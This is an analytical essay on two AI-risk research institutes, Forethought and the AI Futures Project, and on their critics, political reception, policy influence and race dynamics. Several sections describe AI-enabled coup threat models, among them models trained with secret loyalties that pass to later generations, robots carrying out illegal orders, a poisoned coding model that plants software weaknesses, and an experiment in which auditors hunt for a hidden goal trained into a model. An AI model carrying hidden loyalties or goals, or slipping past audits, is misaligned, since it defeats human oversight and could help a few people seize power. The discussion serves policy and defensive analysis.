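This criticism is older than either institute. In *Democratising Risk* (2021), Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp argued that research on existential risk, the threat of human extinction or permanent collapse, relied too much on a single "techno-utopian" outlook. That outlook combined faith in technology, strong concern for the far future and a utilitarian habit of adding up happiness across enormous populations. They pointed out that most people don't share it. They wanted researchers to separate the study of extinction from the outlook's ethical theory, use more varied methods and give the public more say over which risks to take. Cremer also reported that some colleagues had feared for their funding if the paper was published.

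This criticism applies partly to Forethought, which argues that reaching a nearly ideal future might matter even more than avoiding catastrophe, and studies how people should divide the resources of space. Those priorities make much less sense to someone who gives little weight to the very distant future. Forethought's work on coups doesn't depend on longtermism, because almost everyone has reason to oppose a small group seizing power. The AI Futures Project's forecasts don't depend on it either, since they concern what will happen rather than what would be good.

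Venkatesh Rao, a blogger with many friends in these circles, makes a more general version of the charge in *EA Safety* (2026), about a large network that includes EA, AI safety research and parts of the AI industry. He thinks its members are good at expressing uncertainty within a model but bad at doubting the model itself. In his view, they debate whether to be 60 or 80 per cent confident but rarely ask whether another discipline or moral tradition might reveal something their framework can't represent.

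Forethought has a partial answer. It lists "choosing the wrong frames for research" among the most likely ways it could fail, and MacAskill co-wrote *Moral Uncertainty*, a book about how to act when you don't know which moral theory is correct. Rao could reply that assigning weights to rival theories is another example of the habit he dislikes. Admitting that a framework might be wrong is also much easier than letting someone with a different framework change the work.

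Andy Masley's reaction to *AI 2040: Plan A*, reproduced in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* (Mowshowitz, 2026), is a good example of what Rao means. Masley reviewed the scenario before publication. He had no idea whether AI progress would be extremely rapid, whether alignment was very difficult or how easily AI could replace human labour, but once he accepted the group's assumptions on all three, he was surprised by how hard it was to find flaws in its conclusions. His reaction is useful evidence that the scenario is coherent, but it doesn't resolve anything that sceptics dispute.

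### Paying for criticism

The AI Futures Project has done more than most research groups to invite criticism of its work. It hired Richard Ngo, a former OpenAI researcher, as a part-time consultant, and much of his job over about a year was to criticise drafts of *AI 2040*. The group acted on some of his objections and rejected others. It then asked him to publish his remaining objections alongside the launch and did not review his text first. Ngo told readers that the group had paid him and that they shouldn't treat him as fully unbiased.

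This was an honest arrangement, and Ngo disagreed with the group on important points, including how sudden a takeoff would be. But the group already knew him well. He had worked on AI governance at OpenAI, as Kokotajlo had, and he had reviewed *AI 2027*. His criticism shows that people inside the network can disagree about basic assumptions, but it doesn't show that the group had found the objections an outsider would raise.

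The prizes were open to anyone. Kokotajlo and colleagues offered $100 for finding an error in *AI 2027*, at least $250 for changing their minds about a forecast important enough to substantially change the story, and $2,500 for a high-quality alternative scenario. Johnson and titotal each received $500, which is good evidence that the offer worked for people who could find errors in the code.

The largest prize was less useful for reaching people who reject the premise. The group considered one past scenario, *How AI Might Take Over in 2 Years*, good enough to win. An early response to the invitation, by a writer called Yitzi, imagined a stock market crash, a conflict over Taiwan and public protests together delaying the intelligence explosion into the next decade without preventing it. Narayanan and Kapoor don't write such scenarios. When the *AI 2027* team asked them what the world would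 look like in 2027, they said it would look much like 2025. They consider detailed scenarios meaningful only to people who already expect superintelligence, so a prize for the best one would not have attracted them.

The group also took public bets. Kokotajlo and colleagues announced the terms of two soon after the scenario came out:

| Opponent | The opponent's claim | Stakes | Judges |
|---|---|---|---|
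| Diego Basch | AI won't reach the superhuman coder milestone by the end of 2028 | $100 each | Guillermo Rauch |
| Jan Kulveit | *AI 2027* will prove less accurate than Kokotajlo's 2021 forecast, *What 2026 Looks Like*, as of April 2028 | Kulveit risks $800 to win $100 | Some of Zvi Mowshowitz, Philip Tetlock, Daniel Eth and the three leading AI systems |

The bet makes sense for Kulveit only if he is at least 89 per cent confident of winning, while the group needs only an 11 per cent chance. Even at those odds, one of Kokotajlo's colleagues disagreed with him and joked that they were giving money away to Kulveit.

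Unlike most arguments about AI, bets commit both sides to a date and a judge. Basch and Rauch come from the wider technology industry, but Kulveit is an AI safety researcher, and two of his three possible human judges have ties to the institutes. Mowshowitz reviewed *AI 2027*, and Eth co-wrote Forethought's paper on the software intelligence explosion. The third, Tetlock, is a psychologist who studies forecasting and is more independent. The stakes are also too small to make anyone with a six-figure research budget more careful.

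Forethought advertises no comparable programme to donors. On its Manifund page, a reader called Serhat asked what findings would make Forethought conclude that a major part of its research agenda was wrong. About two months later, nobody had answered him there. He also objected that Forethought's estimate of the returns to research effort spans the threshold for an explosion. This objection was weaker, because Davidson and Houlden acknowledge this themselves and give an even wider range than he did. His question about the research agenda was good, and Forethought could have answered it in a few paragraphs.

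### Arguing with outsiders

Narayanan and Kapoor are the most prominent critics who work outside this network, and the AI Futures Project has engaged with them at length. Kokotajlo debated Narayanan in June 2025 on Bankless' *Runaway Superintelligence or Normal Technology?*, and he and Lifland each debated Kapoor. The group also replied in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, writing that "the strongest response we can offer their claims is our entire corpus". This won't persuade someone who doubts the assumptions behind all of that work, though most researchers would also point a critic to their earlier work.

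Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, thought Scott Alexander mostly talked past them in his reply. Alexander treated recursive self-improvement as a central disagreement and was surprised that they had barely mentioned it. They had said little about it because they think better algorithms won't remove outside limits such as regulation and slow adoption. They had also predicted that AI would not do much better than trained teams of people at forecasting elections. Alexander answered that there was no reason for humans to have evolved to be ideal forecasters. But they had meant people with training and computers, whose abilities keep improving.

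They didn't accuse Alexander of bad faith, and they thought moderated conversations worked better than written replies. They describe a problem that affects both sides, in which each view's assumptions, vocabulary and ways of reading evidence make the other view hard to understand. Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who writes about AI, had a similar reaction to *AI 2040*. He wrote that it seemed so implausible that he didn't know where to start, and that people on each side could hardly believe the others were serious.

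Talking in person achieved more. At a workshop in July 2025, Larsen, Kapoor and the AI researcher Nicholas Carlini spent two days with others looking for strong disagreements about the near future and were surprised to find none. Carlini then drafted a joint statement, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, published in Asterisk, which Kokotajlo, Lifland and Narayanan also signed. They agreed that nobody has solved alignment, that AI should not control critical systems such as nuclear weapons, and that independent auditors should evaluate the most advanced models. They also agreed that a secret intelligence explosion would be dangerous, though two of them doubted it would happen.

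The AI Futures Project and people who reject its premise agreed on policies without first having to agree on a forecast, which is the best evidence that the project can reach such people. Agreement between opposing camps is better evidence than agreement within one, but both camps can still be wrong. Their agreement about the future has held up less well. They all thought that AI able to do virtually everything people can do would probably not arrive before 2029. A year later, the AI Futures Project expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, which makes the shared prediction much harder for it to defend.

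### Has a narrow circle caused mistakes?

A critic who lists shared employers still has to show that an institute got something wrong and that the shared background was the likely reason. The AI Futures Project's old timelines model, which made no allowance for discoveries getting harder, is a poor example of such an error because Davidson and Thorstad, who had both worked in the same network, already knew about the problem. The omission looks more like carelessness than a blind spot shared by the whole network.

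The group's record on how society will react supports this criticism more. Narayanan and Kapoor call the technical predictions in *What 2026 Looks Like* "eerily accurate", but say its predictions about social effects were mostly wrong even in direction. They say Kokotajlo conceded this in a discussion with one of them. He has since said he overestimated some effects, especially AI-powered persuasion, and underestimated others, such as AI companies' revenue. The largest error the group found when it graded *AI 2027* also concerned public opinion. A team made up mostly of forecasters and computer scientists might well make this kind of mistake, and experts on politics or public opinion could help correct it.

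It's also possible that social effects are just harder to predict. Narayanan and Kapoor say no one knows what these effects will be over the next few years. Outsiders have weak spots too. In 2025, the two thought AI researchers were nowhere close to recursive self-improvement. METR's later report on Anthropic doesn't prove them wrong, but it makes their confidence look misplaced.

### The attacks of September 2026

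In September 2026, links to EA became a political problem. *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Nolan and Forlini, 2026) reports that the US Department of War posted the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism". Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth accused the movement of using "sanctimonious rhetoric" to bully the military, and Emil Michael, the Pentagon's head of research, called its ideology dangerous. *Behind the Trump administration's pro-AI meme campaign* (Gold, 2026) reports that the administration also ran a meme campaign that cast effective altruists as the enemy. *Trump allies open new front on Anthropic CEO* (Curi and Caputo, 2026) reports that Trump's allies tried to make Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, the face of AI "doomerism".

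Nolan and Forlini describe the campaign as an attempt to discredit worries about AI before they lead to new laws. Those worries extend far beyond EA. In a Politico poll they cite, 63 per cent of Americans saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity. EA is still easy to attack. In a 2024 survey of the movement, about 70 per cent of respondents leaned left, 69 per cent were men and 75 per cent were white, and their average age was 32. These figures give some support to the complaint about narrowness, but they describe the whole movement, not the twenty or so people at the two institutes.

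The administration treats EA as an obstacle to the AI industry, but writers on the left attacked it at the same time for nearly the opposite reason. Gyauch-Lewis (2026), in *The Sudden Return of Effective Altruism*, argues that EA serves the people who own that industry, and that Silicon Valley's elite embraced the movement because it justified the oligarchy they wanted to build. Unlike titotal, neither the administration nor Gyauch-Lewis identifies a mistake in a forecast or paper by the two institutes.

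Defenders of EA mostly answered that the officials had misunderstood who its members are. In *Effective Altruism is about asking questions*, Olvera (2026) argues that people who think AI will probably kill everyone are a loud minority, and that many people now join AI safety work without any interest in EA. She points out that MacAskill himself was disappointed by the arguments of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the best-known book from the most pessimistic wing. This is a fair answer to anyone who thinks the movement has a single opinion about AI, but it doesn't do much to answer the complaint about Forethought, whose founders came from the centre of EA.

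The attacks could still lead officials to ignore the institutes. *AI 2040: Plan A* depends on an American president negotiating a deal with China, and officials who regard EA as un-American have an easy excuse not to read it. The AI Futures Project might escape the EA label, because Kokotajlo is best known as a former OpenAI employee who criticised the company, and he discussed *AI 2027* with the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck in 2025. Forethought will find this much harder, because one of its founders also founded the EA movement.

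## Has their research changed decisions outside their own circle?

The institutes' research can do little good if officials refuse to read it. Both groups can show that they have readers. It's much harder to show that someone with power acted differently because of what they read. Five levels of evidence help to separate the claims:

1. **Attention.** People read the research or hear about it.
2. **Endorsement.** Someone outside the institute judges the work to be right or useful.
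3. **Adoption.** An organisation puts an idea into a rule, a plan or a budget.
4. **Changed outcome.** The rule or plan has an effect, such as an audit that catches a tampered AI system.
5. **Counterfactual impact.** The effect would not have happened, or would have come later, without the institute.

An institute can sometimes show that it influenced a company before anyone knows whether the resulting policy works. For example, the company may have adopted a safety rule that the institute proposed and that the company's staff would never have thought of.

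### Forethought's list of results

Forethought gives donors a list of its achievements. For each one, the table shows the highest level that the public evidence supports if Forethought's factual claims are accurate.

| Result | Level | Is the other party in the EA network? |
|---|---|---|
| More than 100,000 views of its research | Attention | Unknown |
| MacAskill's interview with 80,000 Hours, viewed 140,000 times on YouTube | Attention | Yes |
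| 80,000 Hours' ranking of the world's problems | Adoption | Yes |
| Advice to staff at AI companies | Attention | Partly |
| Contributions to the *International AI Safety Report* | Endorsement | Mostly not |
| The Safe Artificial Intelligence Fund | Adoption | Apparently not |
| A fellowship at the Future of Life Foundation | Adoption | Partly |

The careers adviser 80,000 Hours told Forethought that Forethought's research was one of the main influences on its new ranking, which puts extreme concentration of power second. The ranking could affect many people's careers, but MacAskill co-founded both organisations. It would be stronger evidence of the research's influence if 80,000 Hours could say how many people had changed jobs because of the ranking and what they had achieved since.

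The Safe Artificial Intelligence Fund is a better candidate for influence outside EA. Its founder, Geoff Ralston, is a former president of Y Combinator, a well-known investor in start-ups. Forethought says on one page both that its research "helped to catalyze" the fund and that it "led to the creation of" the fund. The second wording implies that Ralston wouldn't have started the fund otherwise, while the first would still be true if he had already been planning it. Ralston could settle this, but a donor would still need to know whether the companies he invests in have made AI any safer.

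Forethought also describes the *International AI Safety Report* as the work of more than 100 representatives of 33 countries and intergovernmental bodies. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) explain that a team of over 30 people wrote the 2026 edition, while the panel of national representatives gave only technical feedback. Davidson and his Forethought colleague Rose Hadshar were two of the 24 members of the writing group. Their selection shows that people outside Forethought value their expertise, but not that those people share Forethought's views, since the group also included Sayash Kapoor, who rejects much of what Forethought expects. The report makes no policy recommendations, and none of its eight sections on particular risks is mainly about coups, so governments couldn't have adopted Forethought's proposals by following it.

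The claim about AI companies is the hardest to check. Forethought has advised companies on their model specs, the documents that set out how an AI system should behave, but it doesn't name the companies or say what they changed. The best evidence is a comment on Forethought's Manifund fundraising page by Ethan Perez, a safety researcher at Anthropic. He wrote that Forethought's work had been among the biggest influences on his research and had raised several areas that he and some of his collaborators "hadn't previously considered or prioritized". His comment is direct testimony that Forethought changed what someone worked on, which none of the other claims in the table provides. But it's two sentences long, and he doesn't say what the new areas were.

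### The argument about coups

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) is the best test of outside influence because its specific recommendations can be compared with what companies and governments did next. It argues that even a dictator depends on people who can refuse to cooperate, and that AI able to outperform human experts could remove that check on power.

A leader could openly replace people with AI systems that obey only the leader. Forethought imagines an army hurriedly buying robot soldiers during a crisis. The developers train them to follow both the law and the head of state but never decide which takes priority, so some robots carry out illegal orders.

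Secret loyalties would allow the same thing without anyone noticing. The chief executive of an AI company could order an obedient AI workforce to make the next generation of systems secretly loyal to him. That generation would build the same loyalty into its successors, until some of them controlled weapons.

A small group could also keep the most capable AI for itself and use it to design weapons, hack into military systems or plan a takeover. Forethought estimates that an AI company in 2030 might be able to run 1 to 10 billion copies of a system as capable as a person. Since each copy could work about five times as many hours as a human employee, together they would do the work of 5 to 50 billion people. This assumes the AI needs no more computation than a human brain. Even if the estimate were a thousand times too high, the company would have the equivalent of at least five million extra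 workers, and past coups have succeeded with a few battalions.

Forethought recommends that AI companies train their systems to refuse to help with coups, and that independent auditors look for secret loyalties. It also recommends security measures that would stop even a company's own executives from tampering with a model. It says governments should write these requirements into laws and contracts, buy military AI from several suppliers, and make sure nobody can command enough of it to seize power alone. It advises governments against merging the leading AI projects into one unless that is necessary to reduce other risks.

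### What have AI companies done?

Anthropic has adopted something very close to the first recommendation. In January 2026 it published the constitution it uses in training its general-access Claude models. The law review article *Corporations Constituting Intelligence* quotes a passage saying that Claude, like a soldier who might refuse to fire on peaceful protesters, should refuse to help "concentrate power in illegitimate ways", even if Anthropic asks. Forethought had proposed such rules nine months earlier and had named the leaders of AI projects as one of the main dangers.

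The idea could plausibly have reached Anthropic through Carlsmith, who had praised Forethought's coup research and had worked on the same team as Davidson. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, he wrote that he would start there in mid-November 2025 and help to design Claude's character and constitution. But he arrived only about two months before the constitution was published, and the example of a soldier refusing an unjust order is much older than any of these documents, so Anthropic's staff could easily have thought of it themselves. If Carlsmith was the link, the idea also spread through people who already knew one another, though the result now affects everyone who uses Claude.

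The rule might not stop the people Forethought worries about most. A chief executive who wanted to seize power could train another model without the rule, so Forethought also recommends audits and strict security.

OpenAI's rules overlap less with Forethought's advice. The red-line principles in its *Model Spec* (2025) forbid using its models for mass surveillance, to manipulate people, or to erode participation in civic processes. All of these would help a would-be dictator, but the red lines don't mention coups. *Our approach to the Model Spec* highlights OpenAI's promise never to use system messages, the instructions it gives a model before a conversation, to deliberately make ChatGPT less objective. This would rule out giving an AI a hidden agenda through system messages, but not through training.

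OpenAI also gives a reason not to follow Forethought too far. If it trained models to choose which instructions to obey based on its own view of what is good for society, it would be judging moral questions for everyone. A model that refuses illegitimate orders needs some idea of legitimacy, and the company that trains it will strongly influence that idea.

Some of the influence has gone from AI companies to researchers. In *The importance of AI character*, MacAskill and Davidson (2026) credit Claude's constitution and OpenAI's spec with drawing more attention to the subject. The companies had their own reasons to write these documents, since they have to decide how their products behave.

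Other company decisions match the report's recommendations, but this doesn't show that anyone used it. Forethought recommended giving AI with powerful hacking abilities first to people who protect critical systems. Anthropic did this in Project Glasswing, which helped important organisations strengthen their defences before Anthropic released a model with much better cyber skills. But computer security researchers have long warned defenders before publishing a weakness, so Anthropic could have had the idea without Forethought. *How should we update on AI enabled coups post Mythos* calls Glasswing a useful precedent but points out that it also let a few people at a private company decide who could prepare for a serious threat.

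The same tension appears in Transformer's *A Fable about the future of power*. Anthropic's staff use its Fable model to automate much of their AI research, while built-in safeguards prevent customers from using it for frontier AI development. Forethought warned generally about exclusive access, but its advice on AI research abilities was narrower. It wanted companies to share them with employees and auditors, not necessarily with the public. Anthropic follows the advice about employees, but its restrictions could still help one company build the kind of lead Forethought considers dangerous.

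### What have governments done?

Forethought lists no law, regulation or government contract among its results, although a group asking for money would have good reason to mention one. Laws or official documents that clearly adopt its recommendations are hard to find, though officials could have used its ideas later or without giving credit.

The idea of secret loyalties has at least reached other think tanks. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, a report from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, make four recommendations to the US government:

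- Intelligence agencies should test AI companies' security, while private specialists try to poison leading models with bad training data.
- The National Institute of Standards and Technology should write voluntary security guidance.
- The Department of Homeland Security should set up a centre where AI companies and security agencies share information about threats.
- The government's advanced research agencies should hire three programme managers to start work on detecting tampered models, securing AI infrastructure and controlling AI systems.

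Banerjee and Aarne's emphasis differs from Forethought's. Their report opens with a story in which Chinese spies poison an American coding model so that it plants weaknesses in the software it writes. They discuss insiders too, but it is much easier to warn an American official about a foreign enemy than about a president or chief executive who wants to seize power. If their report did draw on Forethought's work, it made the idea easier to promote in Washington by shifting attention away from the people Forethought fears most.

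In *Secret Loyalties in Government AI*, the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank on the American right, points out that the only bodies able to check government AI for hidden loyalties belong to the executive branch. A president could have both the means and the motive to put such loyalties in government AI. The foundation therefore asks Congress to set up an independent evaluator, perhaps inside the Government Accountability Office, which answers to Congress. This proposal is close to what Forethought wants, and the foundation is unlikely to be impressed by EA credentials. But the foundation credits the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, not Forethought, and Congress would still have to act.

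The foundation also reports that the Pentagon signed agreements with four leading AI companies in 2025, each worth up to $200 million. In April of that year, Forethought had recommended buying from several suppliers. Governments often do this anyway, to keep prices down and avoid depending on one company. Forethought also wanted different companies' systems to monitor one another, but signing four contracts doesn't ensure that.

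### A vice president among the readers

The AI Futures Project has reached far more people. By its own count, *AI 2027* attracted about a million visitors, and the group had run about 35 tabletop exercises by the time of its funding appeal. Each exercise takes about four hours and has 8 to 14 participants, or roughly 280 to 490 places in total. Two participants told the group that the exercise had made them change careers. That is less than 1 per cent of the places, though others may have changed careers without telling the group.

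For this question, the officials who took part matter more than the total number of participants. The group planned several exercises for senior officials in Washington in May 2025, and hoped to reach hundreds of people there that year if they went well. It did not report in its fundraising appeal what any official did afterwards. Neel Nanda, who made a small donation, wrote that he would be much more optimistic about the group's influence on policy if it hired someone with substantial policy or lobbying experience. The group already had Larsen, who had founded an advocacy organisation, but he works as a researcher.

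Axios reported that Vice President JD Vance had read *AI 2027*. A scenario was probably more likely to reach him than a technical paper. But his reading it doesn't show that he agreed with it, and no decision he made can be traced to it. In July 2026, Axios described the Trump administration as having only just come around to the idea of AI safety. Stronger AI systems and public worry could explain that change just as well as a scenario published the year before. In September 2026, the same administration was running its campaign against effective altruism.

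Kokotajlo doesn't seem to expect quick results. When the group published *AI 2040: Plan A*, he told Axios that it was still worth proposing the right policy to people who would probably ignore it. An unpopular proposal can be ready when a crisis makes people look for one, but it can also stay unpopular, and it isn't yet possible to tell which will happen to this one.

### A closer route to officials

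The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), the European think tank mentioned above for its funding rules, works much more closely with officials. CFG reports in *CFG's Advanced AI programme finds a new home* that official EU strategies have cited its research and that it regularly gives private briefings to senior policymakers. Its AI team has since become a separate foundation called Arq, led by Max Reddel.

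A citation in a government strategy is better evidence of influence than a million web visitors, because officials chose to include it and anyone can read the passage. But CFG doesn't name the strategies in its announcement, so readers can't tell whether its research shaped a measure or was cited to support one that officials had already chosen. Private briefings are as hard to check as Forethought's advice to companies.

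CFG focuses on European policy, where it can follow particular documents from draft to publication. Forethought often works on questions that no government department yet handles. It has assigned one person, Stefan Torges, to find people to take its ideas further. His work on coups includes policy proposals and methods of auditing for secret loyalties, so its influence could eventually be traced in documents, as CFG reports for its own work.

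### Standards of evidence

Serhat, who asked what would change Forethought's mind about its agenda, made the main objection in the same public comment on Forethought's Manifund page. He had gone through several of its papers and thought their conclusions were stronger than the evidence. He wrote that the coups report describes plausible threats but gives no evidence of their relative likelihood and no way to test whether its safeguards would reduce them. He also objected to counting publications, podcast views and influence within one research community as impact, because none of these shows that a danger has been reduced.

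His complaint about likelihood has a partial answer. The Cognitive Revolution's *What if Humans Weaponize Superintelligence*, the page for a podcast interview with Davidson, gives an estimate of 10 per cent for AI-enabled coups over the next 30 years, or about a third of one per cent a year if spread evenly. Readers can tell from this roughly how worried Davidson is, but not whether a coup by a president with an obedient robot army is more likely than one by a chief executive with secretly loyal software. A government with a limited budget would need to know that. No such coup has ever happened, so any answer would rest mostly on judgement, but Forethought could still publish its rough odds for each route.

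Researchers can test some of the safeguards. The Foundation for American Innovation describes an experiment in which researchers trained a hidden goal into a model and asked auditors to find it. Auditors who had the model's weights and training data found the goal, but a team that could only ask the model questions did not. This supports Forethought's advice to give auditors access to a model's internals and training data, and it suggests that most outside audits, which lack that access, would miss a secret loyalty. Even auditors with access might miss one in a real case, because a chief executive with superhuman AI might hide it far better than the researchers hid their goal.

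Serhat's argument is stronger for the safeguards that depend on institutions. Nobody has tested whether splitting command of a robot army among several officials would stop a determined president, or whether a company's board would notice an executive's tampering. Forethought admits "significant uncertainty" about which rules would work best, which is much easier to defend than its belief that countermeasures could reduce the risk to "very low levels" if work on them starts immediately.

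His point about peers also fits the evidence well. The clearest cases of adoption in Forethought's list involve 80,000 Hours and organisations close to it. An idea's popularity among people who already share most of your assumptions is weak evidence that it's correct, and even weaker evidence that it has made anyone safer.

### Does this work distract from present harms?

AlgorithmWatch, a Berlin campaign group, thinks success at getting attention could itself do damage. In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, Müller and Spielkamp argue that talk of superintelligence treats one possible future as a given, so people debate how to prepare for it instead of asking what kinds of AI they want and who should be allowed to build them. They also argue that it draws attention and money away from harms AI already causes, such as discrimination, election misinformation and environmental damage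 from data centres.

Müller and Spielkamp quote, as a sign of optimism about technology, the remark in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* that relying on aligned superintelligence to solve other problems makes sense in many cases. MacAskill and Moorhouse raise that plan mainly to explain why it isn't enough. Müller and Spielkamp acknowledge this a little later, when they quote the paper again as a sign of pessimism. They are right that the paper's list of grand challenges leaves out environmental damage from AI's energy use.

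The claim about money is harder to establish. Müller and Spielkamp point to the $336 million that Open Philanthropy had directed to AI safety, but they don't show that the money would otherwise have gone to work on discrimination. A donor who worries about superintelligence might have given it to another long-term cause. Officials' time is a better example of diverted resources, because a minister who spends an afternoon in a tabletop exercise can't spend it on welfare algorithms. Whether that is a good use of the afternoon could depend on whether superintelligence is decades away or the AI Futures Project is right about 2027.

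Forethought's work on coups also overlaps with AlgorithmWatch's concerns. Müller and Spielkamp complain that longtermists neglect slow routes to disaster, such as human rights abuses that weaken democracy until countries can no longer cooperate against serious threats. The coups report covers surveillance, censorship, propaganda and the gradual removal of limits on a leader's power. Independent audits and rules on how governments use AI would help with both sets of problems.

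AlgorithmWatch can show results more easily than Forethought, which has to persuade people to prevent problems that haven't happened yet. When AlgorithmWatch studied regional elections in Germany and national elections in Switzerland, it found that chatbots' safeguards against election misinformation often didn't recognise regional candidates. A company can fix that fault, and AlgorithmWatch can repeat the test to see whether it did.

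### Does early research have a good track record?

Forethought answers demands for results partly by citing history. It argues that research on important, neglected topics has done surprisingly well, and it considers the early work of Nick Bostrom, Carl Shulman, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano crucial to much of today's effort to reduce AI risk. Yudkowsky was writing about the dangers of superhuman AI in the early 2000s, when hardly anyone in government or industry was interested, so his work would have looked like a failure if judged after two years by its effect on laws.

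Forethought's list includes only successes, so it suffers from survivorship bias, the mistake of judging a strategy only by the people for whom it worked. We remember these four because their subject became important. A fair test would also count researchers who spent years on other strange and neglected dangers that never arrived. In 1986, for example, Eric Drexler's book *Engines of Creation* warned about self-copying molecular machines. A small community of researchers prepared for them, but nobody has built one. Four successes among eight such efforts would make Forethought look like an excellent investment, but four among 400 would be a success rate of 1 per cent.

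The research could be worth funding even if only 1 per cent of papers succeed. Forethought published just over 20 papers in its first year, and its baseline budget for 2026 is $4.1 million, so each paper costs very roughly $200,000. If one in a hundred succeeds, that success has to be worth about $20 million to cover the cost of all hundred. Even slightly reducing the chance of a coup in a country with a powerful military would be worth far more than that. But the argument works only if the successes reduce the danger, and a popular podcast or a new line in a career guide might not.

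In the discussion below *Forethought has room for more funding*, a Forethought staff member wrote that the expected impact of its work is hard to quantify. Dalton, who calls Forethought's research "hits-based", thinks it's unclear how to do even a rough calculation. This is a fair description of early research, and better than inventing a number. But it's still possible to check later which papers mattered, even if no one could predict it.

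The historical argument also conflicts with the institutes' own forecasts. Early work on AI risk took a decade or more to have much effect, but the AI Futures Project's November 2026 update brought its forecast for a superhuman AI researcher forward to 2027. Forethought says one of its most likely ways to fail is being too slow if advanced AI arrives extremely soon. It responds that interested people now hold influential positions and can act on good ideas quickly. If so, evidence of adoption should appear much sooner than it did for Bostrom or Yudkowsky, and donors needn't wait until 2035 to look for it.

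### How could they tell if they were failing?

Forethought could start by stating how often it expects a paper to change an important decision, because without that rate donors can't tell bad luck from bad research. If it expects one paper in twenty to succeed, and each paper's chances are independent, twenty papers would have about a 36 per cent chance of changing nothing, so a first year without success would prove little. For sixty papers, the chance would fall to about 5 per cent, and donors should begin to doubt the method if none had succeeded. If Forethought expects only one success in a hundred, sixty papers would still have a 55 per cent chance of changing nothing.

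Forethought's 2026 plans for detecting secret loyalties and protecting models from tampering can be tested more directly. If by the end of 2027 no leading company has published safeguards that apply to its own executives and that outside auditors can check, that part of the plans will have failed, even if Forethought has advised many company employees.

The detection research needs a blind test. An independent group could give auditors a mix of normal models and models with planted loyalties, without saying which were which, and count the loyalties they missed and their false alarms. If the new methods did no better than those available in 2025, Forethought's support for them would have achieved little so far.

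Forethought could find out whether its advice changed a company's decision by giving a dated copy to a trusted outsider before the company decided. The outsider could later ask the company's staff what they had already planned and which parts of the decision came from Forethought. The advice could stay confidential, and donors would learn more from the outsider's short summary than from another testimonial.

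The AI Futures Project could test whether its tabletop exercises change officials' decisions. If more officials applied than it had room for, it could choose participants by lottery and, a year later, ask all the applicants whether they had written a contingency plan, requested a briefing or changed a budget. If the participants had done no more of these things than the other applicants, the group would have good reason to spend its time on something else.

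## Do vivid accounts of an intelligence explosion encourage a race?

Some critics think vivid accounts of an intelligence explosion tend to make officials want to race China. An official who spends four hours in a tabletop exercise about superintelligence might leave wanting a treaty with China, but might instead want a bigger budget for beating it. If the critics are right, the institutes would do more harm as more people listened to them.

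The worry that such accounts encourage a race is older than either institute. In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018) treated both an actual race and talk of one as dangerous. They were concerned that developers would cut corners on safety and that the risk of conflict would rise, and they looked for ways to describe AI that would encourage collaboration instead.

### From a warning to a race

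Warnings about an intelligence explosion could start a race by persuading governments and companies that the first to build superintelligence wins. In *AI 2027*, a committee hesitates to stop using a dangerous AI because a Chinese company is two months behind, and a reader could easily conclude that a two-month lead matters a lot. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) warns that the mere possibility of taking over the world by building superintelligence first could set off an arms race.

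A warning could also lead rivals to expect each other to race. A government that would rather hold back may race if it thinks its rival already is. Werner (2024), in *The AI Arms Race Isn't Inevitable*, argued that us-versus-them language wins government support for AI in the United States but gives China a reason to join the race. Rendall and his co-authors don't think China is obviously trying to reach superintelligence first, but they fear it may feel forced to try if the story of a race becomes widely accepted.

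A warning could also attract talent and money to AI development. In Reboot's *The Future is Constructed, Not Predicted*, Saffron Huang, who works on AI's effects on society, compares this to venture capital, where excitement about a technology brings in money that then helps it win the market. The Nature editorial *Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today* also complained that talk of all-powerful machines encourages investment in AI companies and weakens the case for regulating them. Lindsay (2025), in *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology*, applies this complaint to *AI 2027*, among others. In his view, visions of an AI paradise and of an AI apocalypse both help people sell AI products and defence policies.

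Fear of AI has already led talented people to build it. According to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, researchers alarmed by OpenAI's pace left to start Anthropic, now one of OpenAI's strongest competitors. Neither institute played a part in this, since both were founded years later, but a frightening forecast could have the same effect on others.

### A worked illustration

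Suppose two countries must each choose whether to race for superintelligence or hold back. The payoffs are arbitrary, higher numbers are better, and the table is the same for both countries.

| Country's choice | Payoff if the rival holds back | Payoff if the rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 4 | 0 |
| Race | 3 | 2 |

Both countries do best if both hold back, but the worst result for either is to hold back alone. Let p be the probability, in one country's opinion, that its rival will hold back. Holding back is then worth 4p on average. Racing is worth 3p + 2(1 − p), which simplifies to 2 + p. Holding back is the better choice only if

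4p > 2 + p, which means p > 2/3

A country should therefore hold back if it thinks there is a 70 per cent chance that its rival will, but race if it thinks the chance is 60 per cent. A scenario that lowered both countries' estimates from 70 to 60 per cent would start a race that neither wanted, even though the technology had not changed.

Accounts that stress how much the winner gains also make racing more attractive. If the payoff for racing alone rises from 3 to 3.5, a country should hold back only if it is at least 80 per cent confident that its rival will too. If the payoff rises to 4 or more, holding back is never the better choice, even if the country is certain that its rival will hold back.

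Now suppose the warning persuades both countries that racing could mean losing control of AI. The payoff for racing alone falls to 1.5, and the payoff when both race falls to 0.5. Racing is then worth 0.5 + p, so holding back is better whenever p is above 1/6. A country that thinks its rival will probably race should therefore still hold back, as long as it puts the chance of that below 5/6.

The effect of a scenario therefore depends on which messages each reader takes from it. In this example, someone who finishes *AI 2027* convinced that racing is deadly, but also that China has only a 10 per cent chance of holding back, would still race. Fear of losing control can stop a race only if people have some hope that the other side will stop too.

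Commentators have interpreted *AI 2027* very differently. In *My response to AI 2027* (2025), Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, describes the scenario's "race" ending as one where everyone dies "because the US cares too much about beating China". Lindsay quotes the passage about officials who believe they must keep developing AI or lose catastrophically to China, and treats the scenario as a collection of national-security fears.

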